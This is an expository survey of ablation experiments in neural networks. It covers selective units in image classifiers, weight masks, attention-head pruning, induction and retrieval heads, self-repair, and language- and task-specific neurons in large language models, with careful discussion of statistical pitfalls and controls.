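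Removing more selective units did little or no extra damage in three networks, which suggests that the networks did not rely mainly on those units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

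The negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it partly reflects depth. Units in deeper layers tend to be more selective, while removing units from early layers does more damage, so pooling all the layers could give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

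These tests were part of a larger study of why some networks do well on new images while others memorise their training set. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as units were removed. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying such units one at a time may be misleading.

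They also acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features, such as wheels, that several classes share.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. Their main example is a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to sort photographs from Places into 365 kinds of scene. The images that activate it most show beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

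These numbers are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. An overall drop of 0.2 points therefore means that the class drops add up to 0.2 × 365 = 73 points.

| Scene | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Youth hostel | 23 |
| Bedroom | 15 |
| The other 363 classes together | about 35 |
| Total | about 73 |

The other classes lost an average of about 0.1 points each (approximate because the overall accuracies are rounded), though some gained slightly. If removing a unit took one class from 100% accuracy to zero and affected nothing else, overall accuracy would still fall by only 100/365, or 0.27 points. Such a unit is hard to detect from overall performance, so Morcos and colleagues could be right about the average while missing large effects on single classes.

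Many other units behaved like the bed unit. When Zhou and colleagues removed each fifth-layer unit in turn, overall accuracy always fell by less than one point. But for more than half of the units, accuracy on at least one class fell by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points.

The more selective a unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues, but the more it reduced accuracy on the class most affected.

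Zhou and colleagues then removed several fifth-layer units for each class, at each step choosing the unit whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

### How much of the damage is chance

Choosing the largest of 365 drops exaggerates the effect, because some classes will do worse by luck. To estimate by how much, suppose removing a unit changes the result for a share *f* of a class's *n* images, with right answers becoming wrong as often as wrong ones become right. The true drop is then zero, but the measured drop has a standard deviation of about √(*f*/*n*).

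With 200 images and *f* at 4%, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. The largest of 365 such values is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above zero, so one class would appear to drop by about 4 points even if removing the unit harmed no class in particular. If *f* is 10%, the apparent drop is about 7 points. For chance alone to produce a 10-point drop, the removal would have to change the results for nearly a quarter of all images, which seems unlikely when overall accuracy barely moves. Chance therefore probably adds a few points to many of the drops, but it can't explain losses of 23 or 50 points.

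The problem is worse for the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each. The same calculation gives apparent drops of about 10 points when *f* is 4% and 15 points when it is 10%.

Two further results suggest that the class effects are mostly real. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the control for Network Dissection, and removed the resulting mixtures of units one at a time. The largest class drops were smaller for mixtures than for single units, although both were picked as the largest of 365. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. Trained on three AlexNets, it was right for about 38% of the units in two others, which it could not have reached if the worst-hit class were a matter of chance.

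The figures for five and ten units are less reliable. At each step, the procedure picks, from up to 256 units, the one whose removal does the most damage. If *f* is 4%, luck alone would make removing that unit appear to do about 4 points of damage, which could add up to 20 points after five steps. The random units don't control for this, because nobody selected them for the damage they did. A better test would choose the units using half of each class's images and measure the damage on the other half. Zhou and colleagues do not describe doing this.

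### Training with less selective units

To test whether networks have to develop selective units in the first place, Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity to the loss in *Selectivity considered harmful*:

loss = usual classification loss − *α* × average class selectivity

A negative *α* penalises selective units, and a positive one rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos averaged selectivity across the units in each convolutional layer and then across the layers, so that large layers did not dominate the average. They excluded the output layer because its units have to be selective for classes. They trained 20 networks for each value of *α*.

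The table shows results for an 18-layer residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| *α* | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with *α* = 0 |

Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve a smaller residual network's accuracy, but it could cut the network's average selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2 points. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward significantly reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and a large one reduced it to about 25%.

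The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective mixtures. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The exception makes sense because the output layer computes each class's score from mixtures of the units below it, so information about classes has to be available in those units in some form.

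The experiment shows that these classifiers can work well without strongly class-selective units, which neither ablation study could show. This is consistent with the result for the bed unit, because an ordinary AlexNet can rely on such a unit even if different training would have produced a network that doesn't. The penalty also applied only to class selectivity, so the retrained networks may still have had units for wheels, beds or other features that several classes share.

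### Removing groups of units

If several units share a function, removing them together should do more damage than removing them one at a time. Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, 2022) used networks to investigate why the human cortex has separate regions for functions such as recognising faces. They trained one VGG-16 network to identify 1,714 people from their faces and to recognise 423 categories of object. They ranked filters by how much removing them harmed each task. The separation between the two tasks was clearest in the last convolutional layer, where they treated the 20% of filters ranked highest for each task as specific to that task.

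Miao and Dobs (2025) report in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* that removing the face filters from this network cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. (The paper puts the drop at 59.8 points, but the difference between these figures is 62.1.) Removing the object filters cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%.

Removing the face filters mainly impaired face recognition. This selectivity is better evidence for specialisation than the large drop on the filters' own task, which was expected because Dobs and colleagues chose the filters for how much their removal harmed that task. VGG-16 has no separate branches for the two tasks, so the division arose within ordinary layers.

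Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, chose units by their responses instead. They used an AlexNet that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. The training objective was to represent two altered versions of the same photograph in nearly the same way, while keeping the numbers in the representation as independent of one another as possible. With a separate set of pictures, they found units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to the other categories. They then trained an output layer to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that they could measure how silencing each group of units impaired recognition.

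Prince and colleagues used one set of images to find the ten classes that each removal hurt most and another to measure the damage, so that selecting the largest drops would not exaggerate the result. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. The ten classes most dependent on face units lost an average of 53.2 points when those units were silenced and gained 2.4 points when the scene units were silenced instead. The other groups showed similar patterns, which amounts to a double dissociation. Silencing random groups of the same size, matched layer by layer, did not selectively harm particular classes.

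The affected classes also show that a category label can describe a group's function quite loosely. ImageNet has no class for human faces, but removing the face units harmed classification of several dog breeds, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Removing the word units harmed classification of insects, padlocks and wallets.

Across all 1,000 classes, those that activated a group most strongly tended to lose the most accuracy when it was removed, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. Morcos and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between selectivity and overall loss, but they were predicting which units mattered to performance as a whole, while Prince and colleagues were predicting which classes would suffer.

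A filter's response is a weaker guide to which filters matter most within one task. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity with the removal-based ranking in the face-and-object network. Even the measure that agreed best had a correlation of only −0.29 with that ranking. One reason may be that the measures compare faces with other things, whereas the network's task is to tell one face from another, so a filter that responds equally to every face would be rated highly selective even though it doesn't help identify people.

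*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the last layers of a vision transformer, a newer design, the features most active for a class were not the ones that drove the network to choose it, and that some of the most active features even counted against the class.

### Finding the weights that a task needs

Units may be too coarse for some questions, because two functions can use the same unit through different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore searched for the individual weights that a trained network needs for part of its task.

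1. Freeze all the weights of the trained network.
2. Give each weight its own probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Switch weights on or off at random according to these probabilities, and run the network on examples of one subtask only.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the probabilities so that the network does well on the subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights.
5. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above one half.

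The resulting list of kept and removed weights is called a mask. Inverting the mask removes the weights that the subtask needs and keeps the rest.

In one experiment, a fully connected network had to add two pairs of numbers, dropping any hundreds so that each answer was between 0 and 99. The two sums used different inputs and outputs but required the same operation. A single adding circuit would have been enough for both, because the network received only one pair at a time.

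| Weights kept | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Those needed for the second sum | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for the second sum | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would give 1% accuracy. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. In another experiment, networks had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use different weights for different functions but fail to reuse weights when the same function is needed twice.

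"Are Neural Nets Modular?" (Csordás et al., 2021) reports that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 have some weights that mainly serve a single class. The researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, which removed any weights that only the missing class needed. They left the output layer intact so that the network could still name that class. Accuracy fell sharply for the missing class and only slightly for the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the networks often mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

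The same method gave less clear-cut results for language tasks. Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer and a recurrent network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Both networks learned from all kinds of command and could do the full task. The researchers then trained masks on restricted sets of commands, such as only those with short outputs. The masked networks did much worse on the commands left out, although these follow the same rules. This suggests that the networks used some weights for particular combinations of words instead of applying one general rule everywhere.

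Unlike simple ablation, masking involves a kind of training, because a search chooses which of many thousands of weights to keep. The search may find a set of weights that can do the subtask but that the intact network uses differently. The penalty for keeping weights also removes spare copies, which makes a function look more compact than it is. The inverted masks partly address this second problem. If the network had a complete spare copy of the first sum, removing the weights in that sum's mask would not have cut accuracy to 20%.

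### Where ablation can mislead

A small drop in performance after removing one unit is weak evidence that the unit does nothing, because other units may make up for its loss. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units singly and in pairs from a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Removing a pair generally did more damage than the two single removals added together, as we would expect if each unit can partly stand in for the other. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes an extreme case in a language model, where removing a single readable unit had a negligible effect on the predicted next token because many other units carried the same feature. The paper proposes removing the feature's direction from all the units at once.

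A related problem is that networks can recover after retraining. Miao and Dobs kept the face filters permanently switched off and continued to train the network on both tasks. Its accuracy returned to the original level, even with both the face and the object filters off. The task could therefore be done without the filters that the original network needed. Miao and Dobs did not identify which units took over, so we don't know whether a new specialised group formed or the work spread over many units. In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues found that a single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even after they had removed up to 80% of the filters in a layer.

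An ablation can also do damage by giving later layers inputs they never normally receive. For the lemon-and-lime unit B2, the unit's average was a safer replacement value than zero. But in the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, fixing units at their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. ReLU may explain this. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for 95% of images and 10 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, a value it never outputs, while 0 is its usual output. When many units are fixed at their averages together, later layers receive a faint signal from all of them at once. Neither replacement value is always right, so a result is more convincing if it holds for both.

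When several classes depend on the same unit, it is hard to identify the unit's function from the damage caused by removing it. In the digit classifier, removing one unit lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and by around 30 on 6 and 8. Removing another mainly affected the digit 1. The second unit's function is easier to describe, but removing the first reduced overall accuracy far more, by 44.5 points compared with 11.6. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first unit represents features that several digits share.

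The classes that become hardest to recognise after a unit is removed may not match what the unit detects. Removing the bed unit impaired recognition of youth hostels more than bedrooms, but this does not show that the unit detects youth hostels, because bedrooms may contain more other clues to their class.

Class accuracy is also limited because it counts only the images that belong to the class. A damaged digit classifier that answered "5" to everything would score 100% on fives. When Meyes and colleagues removed one unit from their classifier, accuracy on fives rose by 5.7 points while overall accuracy fell by 25.4. Part of that gain may have come from answering "5" too often. A class can also lose accuracy because the network has become biased against that answer, even if it still detects the relevant features. Reporting how often the network wrongly gives each answer, alongside the accuracy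 for each class, would help to distinguish such biases from changes in the network's ability to recognise a class.

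## Removing attention heads and groups of neurons from transformers

An attention head is much like one of AlexNet's branches. All the heads in a layer have the same design, receive the same running vector and work independently, so at the start of training they differ only in their random weights. The layer adds up their outputs, so researchers can ablate one head without changing the others in that layer.

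Attention heads are separated like AlexNet's two groups of filters only within a layer. In AlexNet, a first-layer colour filter could feed only the second-layer filters on the same graphics card, and Voss and colleagues' explanation of the colour division depends on this restriction. The outputs of heads are combined after every layer, so any later head or neuron can use them. However, each head is a small part of its layer, often an eighth or a sixteenth, and Voss and colleagues found specialisation easiest to see in small branches.

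### Heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They concentrated on the encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence, which had six layers of eight heads. Among the heads that contributed most to the translations, they found three roles:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the next token, at least 90% of the time.
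- A syntactic head links words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object.
- A rare-word head, found in the first layer of every model, gives its largest weight to the least common words in the sentence.

A head could seem to track grammar just because related words are often the same distance apart. Voita and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance, and called the head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% higher. The table gives the best head for several relations in two English–Russian models, one trained on WMT, a standard translation data set, and one on film subtitles.

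| From → to | WMT: best head | WMT: fixed distance | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → object | 78% | 41% | 61% | 46% |
| Object → verb | 73% | 41% | 84% | 46% |
| Verb → subject | 45% | 35% | 77% | 45% |
| Noun → adjective | 74% | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The heads for objects do much better than the rule. A head that links nouns to their adjectives may only be tracking position, since English adjectives usually come just before the noun.

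Voita and colleagues tested how many encoder heads the model needed by giving each one a gate and continuing training with a penalty for open gates. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. On WMT, the model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. On subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score. A subtitle model with 17 heads still had every role the researchers had identified. With fewer heads, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

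The encoder's other weights could adjust while the heads disappeared, so these numbers measure how few heads a model needs after retraining, not how many the original model used. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads without retraining from an English–French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer and from BERT, a text-classification model with 144 heads. When they removed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time, only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. They counted a change as significant if it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so about one of the eight could be luck.

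Removing several heads at once did more damage. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of all the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance fell noticeably, but removing more made it drop sharply. Most layers could be cut to one head if the other layers were left intact. But in the last layer of attention from the decoder to the English sentence, keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from about 36. As with the pairs of units that Meyes and colleagues removed from a digit classifier, a head that seems unnecessary when removed alone may matter when others are removed too.

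Heads that can be removed after training may still be useful during it. Voita and colleagues pruned a WMT model to 26 of its 144 heads, and it scored 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. Michel and colleagues found that the heads of a smaller translation model became unequal in importance during training. The heads mattered about equally after one or two passes through the data, but from the tenth pass onwards, the researchers could remove up to 40% of them and keep at least 85% of the original score.

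*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a simplified mathematical model in which something similar happens. If the task depends on *F* hidden features and the model has *H* heads, one can remove about *H* − *F* heads after training with little loss. The remaining heads specialise most clearly when the attention formula lets a head output almost nothing if it has nothing relevant to add. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so such a head has to draw on irrelevant tokens.

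### Heads that copy earlier text

The best-known specialised heads in language models are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. If B followed A, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again.

This takes at least two heads, in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat and the".

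1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "the", with these records.
3. It gives most weight to the position whose record matches.
4. It copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "cat" as the next word.

| Position | Token | Record of previous token | Does the record match "the"? |
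|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | no |
| 2 | cat | the | yes |
| 3 | sat | cat | no |
| 4 | and | sat | no |
| 5 | the | and | no |

The same steps work for invented words, because they don't depend on what the words mean. They require the heads' outputs to be combined after every layer, because the induction head needs the other head's record and could not get it if the two were in separate branches.

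*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal test with artificial sequences of tokens, which a model can predict only by learning their pattern from the text itself. Setting the output of every induction head to zero left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicting no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did slightly better than chance, but far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little or no effect. The task suits induction heads unusually well, so the result is weaker evidence of how much ordinary text prediction depends on them.

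Retrieval heads copy facts from long texts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them by hiding an unrelated sentence (the "needle") in a long document and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model produced that token, the head's largest attention weight was on the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine out of 10 scores 0.9.

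Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each model. Only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything. After a model was trained further for chat or for longer documents, the same heads still did the copying, and the correlation between the old and new scores was above 0.8. Between different model families, the correlation was below 0.1. Retrieval heads thus appear in every family but in different places, much as AlexNet's colour filters could end up on either card.

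Switching off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. The damaged models still wrote fluently, but when asked about a needle that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, one suggested going to the beach. Removing retrieval heads also made a model worse at maths and general-knowledge questions when it wrote out its reasoning, but hardly affected its direct answers. This may be because written reasoning requires the model to refer back to the question and its earlier steps.

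Researchers have since reported heads with other functions. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), removing a few heads from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, sharply reduced the personality traits that the researchers had tried to bring out. The model's text stayed coherent and its general-knowledge score held steady. Its score on following instructions also held up, at least when the removed heads were in layer 20. Removing random heads did not weaken the traits.

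### Shared heads and compensation

Removing heads can show that a function needs them, but those heads may also serve other functions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this overlap by looking for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble the speech of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. If separate heads supported grammar and meaning, the sets for the two disorders should share few heads.

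Across 13 comparisons, the Broca and Wernicke sets had 517 heads in common, about three times the 165 expected by chance. The overlap was clearly above chance in 11 of the 13. The same heads can therefore contribute to both kinds of error, but this does not tell us what they do in an undamaged model. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats the results of removal experiments in general as a stress test of the model, not as a description of the removed part's normal function.

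*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports a cleaner separation. Filter heads pick out the items in a list that meet a condition, such as being a fruit. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the study compared 79 filter heads with 79 "function vector" heads, which an earlier study had linked to carrying out a task given by examples. Only seven heads were in both groups. Removing the filter heads ruined the model's performance on the filtering task, while removing the function vector heads did little harm.

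Even seven shared heads is more than we should expect by chance. The model has 5,120 heads, so two random groups of 79 would share about 1.2 (79 × 79 / 5,120). Both types are most common in the middle layers, which explains part of the difference. The two groups are mostly separate, but some heads may have both roles.

The number of heads a function depends on also seems to vary. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that removing heads linked to functions such as recalling facts hurt performance much more than removing the same number of random heads, but some functions depended on a few distinctive heads and others on many. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), removing one of 384 heads measurably weakened a model's ability to tell apart different senses of a word. The important heads in this model were less affected by changes in word order and part of speech than those in a much smaller model,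 whose important heads may have been doing something simpler that happened to help.

The opposite problem occurs when removing a head does little harm because other parts compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of a token, without passing through later layers. The amount of repair is then:

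self-repair = change in score after removal + direct effect

If a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the right token, and no other part of the model reacts to its removal, the score falls by 2.0 and self-repair is zero. If the score falls by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. The study looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. It found that the model made up some of the lost contribution for many heads in later layers, though usually not all of it.

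*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with losses. The study also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading candidate for the next token. If removing a head reduces that score, these layers may lower it less, which would look like repair even if no spare head had taken over the missing head's job.

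The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls the evidence from removing heads conclusive proof that some are specialised. "Conclusive" is fair if the claim is that some functions depend much more on some heads than on others. The aphasia results are a good reason not to assume that each head has only one function.

### Heads in models that process images

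The vision examples so far are mostly convolutional networks and the language examples are transformers, so a difference between them could come from the design or from the data. Vision transformers help to separate these explanations because they process images with the same kind of attention heads that language models use for text.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) examined the heads of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, and its representation of an image is a sum to which each head contributes. The researchers could therefore search automatically for the descriptions that best accounted for a head's contributions across many images. For many heads, the descriptions mostly concerned one kind of property, such as colour for one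 head, shape for another and place for a third.

CLIP's heads for colour and shape resemble the division in AlexNet more than anything Voita and colleagues found in their translation models. Heads of the same general design track verbs and objects in the translation models and colours and shapes in CLIP, so what they specialise in seems to depend on the data. The comparison isn't perfect, because CLIP also learned from captions, which often mention colours, shapes and places. A vision transformer trained on images alone would be a better test.

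Like Network Dissection, the method chooses labels from a fixed collection of descriptions, so it can return a plausible label even for a head that does several things. Gandelsman and colleagues did get some evidence for the labels by removing heads connected with location when CLIP was classifying birds whose usual background could mislead it. CLIP's accuracy on the hardest groups of pictures improved.

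*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, suppressing the heads linked to one function harmed that function much more than suppressing the heads linked to another function did. The functions included recalling facts about what a picture shows and recalling facts from text.

### Neurons for languages and facts

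Single neurons seldom determine what a feed-forward layer does, so researchers also remove neurons in groups. Languages are a convenient test case because researchers can easily collect text in each language and check which languages the model can still handle.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, selected neurons that were active much more often in some languages than in others. For each neuron, they calculated the share of tokens in each language that activated it and divided these shares by their total, which gives numbers *p*₁ to *p*<sub>n</sub> that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy:

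entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*<sub>n</sub> ln *p*<sub>n</sub>)

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 3% of Chinese tokens and 3% of Vietnamese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum gives about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which have an entropy of 0.37. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has the maximum entropy, 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they were active often enough in at least one language.

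In the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons for seven languages, out of 2.29 million. About 5,000 to 6,000 belonged to each language except English, which had 836. These neurons were most common in the first few and last few layers. Tang and colleagues set the neurons to zero, one language at a time, and asked GPT-4 to grade the model's answers in each language from 1 to 10.

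| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing about 0.2% of the model's neurons nearly halved its score for Chinese, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The groups are not fully separate, however. Removing the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as removing the French ones did. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters that the two languages share. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that the way these models represent languages depends more on writing system than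 on grammar. In an example from Tang and colleagues that fits this view, the model without its neurons for simplified Chinese answered a question in a mixture of traditional characters and English, but kept to the subject.

Removing random neurons may be too weak a control for removing language neurons. A neuron chosen for being very active in French changes a lot when researchers set it to zero, whereas a random neuron may be near zero already. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) corrected for this by replacing each language neuron's activation with its average for other languages, then moving random neurons in the same layers by equally large amounts, relative to how much each neuron normally varies. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the random neurons did about 1% as much damage as changing the language neurons, and it damaged all languages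 equally. The size of the change therefore can't explain the earlier results.

Other studies have found similar contrasts for narrower groups of neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) tested neurons in Llama-3 that distinguish parts of speech. Removing the verb neurons changed 46.3% of the model's verb labels, while removing random neurons changed 4.5%. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neurons specific to a culture mostly affected text about that culture. Culture neurons that were not also language neurons accounted for about 76% of the effect.

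Claims about where models store facts are more controversial. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues gave a model sentences with a missing word, such as the capital of a country, and estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the right answer. They called the few neurons with the largest and most consistent contributions to a fact its "knowledge neurons". Suppressing these neurons made the model less likely to give the right answer, and amplifying them made it more likely.

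The removal results support the claim that a few neurons strongly influence particular completions, but "knowledge" usually means more than this. Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can also use the fact in an argument or recognise it in different words. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and had not shown that models could reason with what these neurons store. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) adds that the same methods can find and edit neurons for grammatical patterns. The methods might therefore pick out whatever makes a certain word likely in a certain sentence, whether or not a fact is involved.

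### The "language network" and neurons for reasoning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing brain activity when people read sentences and when they read strings of invented words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same test on language models, with 240 sentences and 240 such strings. They set the units with the largest difference in activation to zero, between 0.125% and 1% of all units, and compared the result with zeroing three random sets of the same size.

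In all ten models, removing the selected units greatly reduced performance on tests of grammar and general language understanding. Removing just 0.125% of units had a large effect, while removing random units had very little. With 1% of units removed, one Llama model continued "The quick brown fox" with repeated fragments such as "of An O", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were removed instead.

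People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people, but AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units cannot do any task given in words. This difference limits the comparison with the brain. The result shows that the model needs these units to handle text at all, but it can't show whether they serve language more than reasoning.

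The researchers also tried tests that neuroscientists use to find brain areas for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs, but these worked in only some of the models. A larger follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, covered 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the most responsive 1% of units did no more harm than removing random ones. On one set of maths problems, removing the least responsive units did the most damage. Removing units selected with arithmetic harmed performance on questions about beliefs more than removing units selected with stories about beliefs.

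One possible reason is that both studies removed individual entries of the running vector, and Elhage and colleagues gave reasons not to expect these entries to be meaningful on their own. Another is that both studies selected units by their response, which had also been a poor guide to which filters a face-recognition network needed.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, changed both choices and found much clearer divisions. They studied feed-forward neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights and gave them 46 tasks on language, formal reasoning, the physical world and social situations. Every problem had a partner with a small change that reversed or altered the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated each neuron's contribution as:

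contribution = (activation on original − activation on partner) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between a problem and its partner and also influences the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They then ran the model on a different task and gave these neurons their activations from the partner problem.

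| Neurons selected from | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Neurons from the other domains make a stricter control than random neurons, because they are known to matter for something. Removing the language neurons left reasoning intact, whereas removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' units impaired it. The two results are compatible, since most of Han and colleagues' language tasks test fine points such as choosing between "this" and "these", which a model could get wrong and still understand a question.

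Tasks in the same domain can also share vocabulary and format. For example, all seven physical tasks that the researchers wrote from templates had the same layout. Han and colleagues checked that similar wording did not fully account for the overlap between tasks. They also found that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

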